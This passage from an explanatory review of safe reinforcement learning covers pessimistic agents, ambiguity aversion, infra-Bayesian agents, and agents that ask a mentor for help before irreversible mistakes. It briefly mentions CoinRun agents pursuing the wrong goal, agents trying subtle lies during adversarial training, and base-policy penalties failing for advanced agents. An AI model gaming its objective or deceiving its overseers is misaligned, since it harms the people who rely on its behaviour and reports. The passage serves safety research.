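Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, instead changed the experience from which agents learn how to treat uncertainty. They used meta-learning on agents with memory, which tends to produce a nearly Bayes-optimal agent. Such an agent optimizes only the average result, so it treats a gamble with unknown odds just like one with known odds.

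The researchers wanted two departures from this: sensitivity to risk, meaning how widely the results vary when the odds are known, and sensitivity to ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty. They tested for both with a choice between two urns of ten marbles, where a green marble earned 1 point, a red one lost 1 and a white one earned nothing.

#### A world that expects the worst

To make agents averse to risk, the researchers made the training world work against them. Normally the next state s′ occurs with probability T(s′). In the altered world its probability is proportional to

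T(s′) × exp(βV(s′)),

where V(s′) is the agent's own value estimate for that state. If β is negative, states that the agent likes become rarer. For an urn with five green and five red marbles and β = −1, the chance of green falls from 50% to about 12%, and the urn's average value falls from 0 to −0.76. An urn with only white marbles stays at 0, so the agent learns to prefer it. For small β, the agent's estimate is roughly the mean plus β times the variance.

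As intended, the trained agents usually chose an urn of white marbles over a mixed one when β = −1, and became more willing to gamble as β increased. Like CVaR, though, this method only reweights outcomes that can already happen in training.

#### Marbles of an unknown colour

To study ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 agents on red, green and white marbles. They then trained a separate top-level policy to choose between the urns. In the urn experiments, this policy received only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's value estimates, so that it would respond to disagreement among the agents rather than to particular colours. Its training also included blue marbles, which the ensemble had not been trained on. The researchers then tested it with yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the policy.

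The ensemble's disagreement rose steadily with the number of yellow marbles in an urn. The top-level policy's response to this disagreement depended on its experience with blue marbles. It avoided urns with yellow marbles if blue ones had lost points, and sought them out if blue ones had earned points. The same thing happened in a gridworld where agents walked around collecting marbles. Agents that had learned from harmful blue marbles picked up fewer of the unfamiliar grey ones and missed slightly more of the good green ones.

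So the agents learned a general attitude to novelty from one example. That is useful when designers can supply unfamiliar things that are as bad as the ones to come. But an agent whose surprises have all been pleasant will learn to welcome the next one, as would a turkey whose farmer occasionally brought a new kind of treat.

#### Caution that fades with evidence

Using the lowest of several estimates matches a standard economic model of ambiguity aversion, in which a person holds several prior beliefs and judges each option by the least favourable. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain why a single pessimistic belief can't account for this aversion. Someone who thinks an unknown urn contains mostly red marbles should avoid it when red loses, but choose it if red and green swap values. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments, people avoid the unknown urn both times.

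As evidence comes in, the different beliefs converge, and even the lowest estimate ends up close to the others. Suppose a turkey holds two beliefs about its daily chance of a meal. One starts as if the turkey had already seen one meal and ten missed meals, the other as if it had seen ten meals and one missed. They put the chance of the next meal at 9% and 91%. After 1,000 meals in a row, the figures are 99.0% and 99.9%. A cautious turkey that relies on the lower figure is still almost certain it will be fed the next day. Both beliefs assume a fixed daily chance, so neither accounts for the day the turkey is slaughtered.

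### A steady reward can be a trap

All these agents need an alternative that is actually safe, and they identify it from past data. In an earlier version of their paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain how the digit agents came to rely on the help action. Training usually produces networks with small weights. If an action always earns 0.25, the simplest solution is to ignore the picture and output 0.25. Every network in the ensemble learns this solution, so their predictions for that action agree even on pictures unlike any they have seen.

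The risky action in the two-action example has the same kind of record until the first disaster, so every network will learn to predict 11 for it. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every random sample of identical returns contains the same values. The networks agree, so there is no penalty, and the agent takes the risky action at any value of λ. The turkey's meals also never varied, so a method that looks for steady rewards would rate the feeding trough as one of the safest places to be.

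Designers can supply a safe option themselves, and Grau-Moya and colleagues mention stopping as one default for an agent facing too much ambiguity. But whether stopping is safe depends on where the agent is. If the delivery robot has only stopped on pavements, where it lost one point for the delay, its networks will probably all predict the same one-point loss for stopping on a railway crossing.

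## What can worst-case reasoning and asking for help guarantee?

An agent that plans for the worst plausible world and asks a mentor for help when unsure can provably avoid causing some disasters that nobody has described to it. One set of proofs assumes that the agent's models include the true world, and another assumes that dangerous situations look unfamiliar. Both guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, so they offer little protection against an event that would surprise the mentor too.

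### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that reasons about whole world-models. Each model is a complete theory of how the agent's actions lead to observations and rewards. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Update the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. Rank the models from most to least probable, and keep the top ones until their combined probability passes a chosen share, β. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.
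3. Find the policy with the best worst-case value among those models. Call this the pessimistic value.
4. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to the agent's beliefs, and work out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the answer beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, let the mentor choose the action.

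Suppose a turkey has eaten 1,000 meals and has three models of what comes next. It can go to the trough or forage in the woods, and values range from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Probability | Value of the trough | Value of the woods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer keeps feeding it | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The farmer cuts the ration tomorrow | 8% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The butcher waits at the trough tomorrow | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

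All three models predicted the first thousand meals perfectly, so the meals have not changed the models' probabilities. A turkey that averaged over the models would value the trough at about 0.87 and go there. With β at 80%, the pessimistic turkey considers only the first model and also goes. At 95% it adds the second model, but the worst case at the trough is still 0.7, which is better than the woods, so it still goes. At 99% it also considers the butcher model and stays in the woods.

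### Why nobody has to describe the butcher

If the turkey had only the first two models, it would go to the trough however pessimistic it was. Robust Markov decision processes have the same weakness, because someone must include the danger in the uncertainty set. Cohen and Hutter address this by giving the agent an enormous class of models, such as every world a computer could simulate within limits on time and memory.

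Suppose an event E, such as the turkey going to the trough on the butcher's day, has never happened. If a program can recognize E from the agent's history and next action within slightly tighter limits than those on the model class, the class also contains a model that makes the same predictions as the true world-model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Uneventful experience can't lower this model's probability relative to the true model's, because the two have made the same predictions so far. As long as β is high enough to include this model, any action that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or, if every action has a worst case of zero, defers to the mentor.

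This is the basis of the safety theorem. Let w be the probability that the agent initially gave the true model, and c the twin's initial probability divided by w. The chance that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

This is at least 1 − d when β is at least 1 − d × c × w. If w is 1% and c is one in 1,000, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 99.99995%. With β at 95%, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while at the start, which would raise the probability of the true model. If that probability reached 50%, a β of 99.9975% would be enough.

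The second main result is that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin at every step, and heads earns 1 point while tails earns half a point, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. This result requires the true world and the mentor's policy to be among the agent's models, and real rewards to stay above some positive minimum. It doesn't limit how long the agent could take to catch up with the mentor.

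### What the safety theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to one event at a time, and no single β covers them all. Going to the trough on day 1,001 is one unprecedented event, and going on day 1,002 is another. Because the initial probabilities must add up to 1, the probabilities of disaster on later dates must eventually shrink toward zero. After a thousand meals, the turkey that spread a 1% suspicion of the butcher evenly over 2,000 dates would need a β of about 99.9995% to be sure of considering that the butcher might come tomorrow. It would then also have to consider the butcher coming on every other remaining date, so it would stay away from the trough until all those dates had passed.

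A harmless novelty can also have a twin that predicts zero reward, so a very pessimistic agent also avoids new things that would benefit it. The mentor can correct this by trying something new. If the rewards continue, they refute the twin.

The event must also be recognizable from the agent's history. If the delivery robot has no thermometer or calendar, the moments before a fatal crossing may look exactly like the moments before a safe one. The theorem covers only what the agent causes. If the butcher will find and kill the turkey wherever it goes, every action has a worst case of zero, and the agent satisfies the theorem by deferring to the mentor even though the turkey still dies.

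### Cheaper forms of pessimism

Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only when its class of models is very simple. They hope that approximations will keep most of its safety, perhaps as researchers find better ways to approximate Bayesian reasoning. *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes an approximation that developers could train. An adversary learns to predict low rewards, and the agent practises in the world the adversary describes. There, the agent can try new actions, including subtle lies that no human has had to deal with, and be punished for them before it acts in the real world.

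A common alternative is to penalize an agent for departing from a base policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail for an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but the researchers found evidence of the problem when they fine-tuned a language model. They suggest replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

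### Keeping a set of probabilities

Cohen and Hutter's agent still assigns every model a probability. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep a set of probability distributions, without assigning a probability to each, and choose the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. When it learns something, it keeps track of the value of outcomes it has ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

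In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reported the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. The experiments used two-armed slot machines. In the experiment where an unknown and possibly hostile process controlled the payouts, the first arm paid 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which at worst earned 0.3 points less per pull than the better arm. An ordinary Bayesian agent whose starting beliefs favoured the first arm could fall short by 0.5. But the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage depends on those beliefs, because a Bayesian agent that treated all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would also choose the second arm.

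The other experiment allowed the agents to learn. One arm gave 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30%, but the agents didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the 70% arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with an estimate of how likely a risky world was, while the infra-Bayesian agent used no such estimate. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is how far an agent fell short of the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

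| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong beliefs and no better than one with correct beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, it gave up nearly 40 points in a typical run by avoiding the better arm. A loss of 1,000 points in 1.5% of runs averages 15 points per run, so the Bayesian agent probably scored higher on average in those worlds, even counting its catastrophes.

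Both kinds of agent included the possibility of a trap from the start, so the experiment tests the effect of giving a danger the wrong probability, not of omitting it. The implementation also handles only stateless problems, in which one choice doesn't change the situation for the next, so it could not represent a robot whose turn onto a bridge determines what it can do a minute later. The researchers list multi-step problems as future work.

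### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons it has never tried. One leads to a place where it earns 1 point at every step forever, and the other to a place where it never earns any. Over 1,000 steps, the agent earns 999 fewer points if it presses the wrong button, and it can find out which is which only by pressing one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most guarantees for reinforcement learning exclude this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone regularly resets it to the start.

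*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the learner never observes these chances. Its overall chance of survival is their product, and its regret is how far that product falls below the mentor's. A low average risk isn't enough, because 10,000 rounds that are each 99.99% safe leave only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

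Their first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner find it in the next. Say there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

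A learner can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm combines two rules. It normally follows its best prediction of what the mentor would do. But it asks for help if the mentor has never recommended the predicted action in a similar situation, meaning one within a distance ε. The first rule limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the second limits how bad each one can be:

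total added risk ≤ L × ε × number of mistakes.

Here L measures how quickly the mentor's advice becomes unsafe as situations become less similar. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that L is finite "local generalization". As the planned number of rounds grows, the learner's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero.

The 2025 paper extends this to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets, where the agent must also earn reward. After one irreversible mistake, the agent can lose up to 1 point at every later step, or at most about T points over T steps. If the total risk of such mistakes approaches zero, the average loss per step does too. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states. Two earlier papers assumed finitely many, so their agents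 could eventually ask about every state.

### How often is help needed?

If n numbers describe each state, both the number of questions and the total regret grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The table shows what this means for the questions, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Share of the first million steps with a question | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
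|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A robot with cameras receives thousands of numbers at every step, so although it is guaranteed to become self-sufficient eventually, that could take far longer than any robot will operate. Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with existing examples, so that the agent would not have to cover the whole space of possible inputs by asking for help.

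The guarantee also requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are and to see the whole state. A robot that can't see ice on a bridge fails the second requirement. If its mentor told it to cross in July, it won't ask again in January, because the bridge looks the same.

Even visible changes can be hard to detect. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, reports tests on CoinRun, the game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. When an agent asked for help, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. Ensembles and other standard detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask. Asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability worked better, and so did asking with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed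 probability worked because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, so an agent that hasn't finished the level can still be helped late.

A simpler way for language-model agents to be cautious is to quit. In another study that Plaut describes, researchers tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools. Telling the models when they must quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The study did not compare this instruction with an ordinary one to be careful, so the option of quitting may not have caused the improvement.

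### A mentor who has never seen winter

If the delivery robot's mentor has worked only in summer, it may tell the robot to cross an icy bridge. If the robot then slides into the canal, its regret is zero, because the mentor would have fallen in too. The pessimistic turkey has the same problem. Suppose β is 99% and the turkey is sure that its mentor, an older bird from the same flock, always eats at the trough. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a random margin that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. With that margin, the turkey will defer with a probability of about 14% on the butcher's morning, and if it does, the mentor will send it to the trough.

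Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build a system if no such mentor exists. This is reasonable for known dangers. But a mentor's clean record, like the turkey's, is weak evidence of safety in a black swan, because the record doesn't include one.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a mentor might not recognize a complicated plan as dangerous if the agent proposed it, but would probably never come up with that plan either. Copying what a mentor does may therefore be safer than relying on the mentor to step in. This helps when the danger comes from doing something elaborate and new, but the turkey is in danger because it keeps doing what it has always done.

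### When doing nothing is dangerous

Suppose the robot has stopped on a railway line and a train is coming. The value of staying is 0.1 under both of its models. The ground ahead is unfamiliar, and the value of driving on is 0.95 under one model, which has a probability of 99%, and 0.05 under the other. With β at 99.5%, the robot compares a worst case of 0.05 for driving on with 0.1 for staying, so it stays on the line, accepting an almost certain disaster to avoid an unlikely one that would be slightly worse.

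Cohen and Hutter address this kind of case by having their agent defer to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. They acknowledge a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. If the robot believes that its mentor would drive on, and uses the same random margin as the turkey, it will ask for help with a probability of about 42% at each step. Whether that saves it depends on how many steps remain before the train arrives and how quickly the mentor answers.

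Plaut accepts that human help may come too late and suggests that an agent should act cautiously until it arrives, for example by doing nothing or following a fallback policy. He also argues that high-stakes agents should not be deployed without at least partial supervision. Because commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy them unsupervised anyway, in 2026 he and a colleague, Liaw, studied an agent with no mentor. At each step, their agent either follows its trained policy or abstains. It always abstains in situations too far from its training, and in closer ones it follows the policy until it has enough evidence that doing so loses reward there. The longer the agent is due to run, the further from its training it may explore. If rewards don't drop suddenly and each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution, its average loss per step, compared with the best policy,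 approaches zero as the planned run gets longer. But the proof assumes that abstaining is always safe, and doing nothing on a railway line is dangerous.
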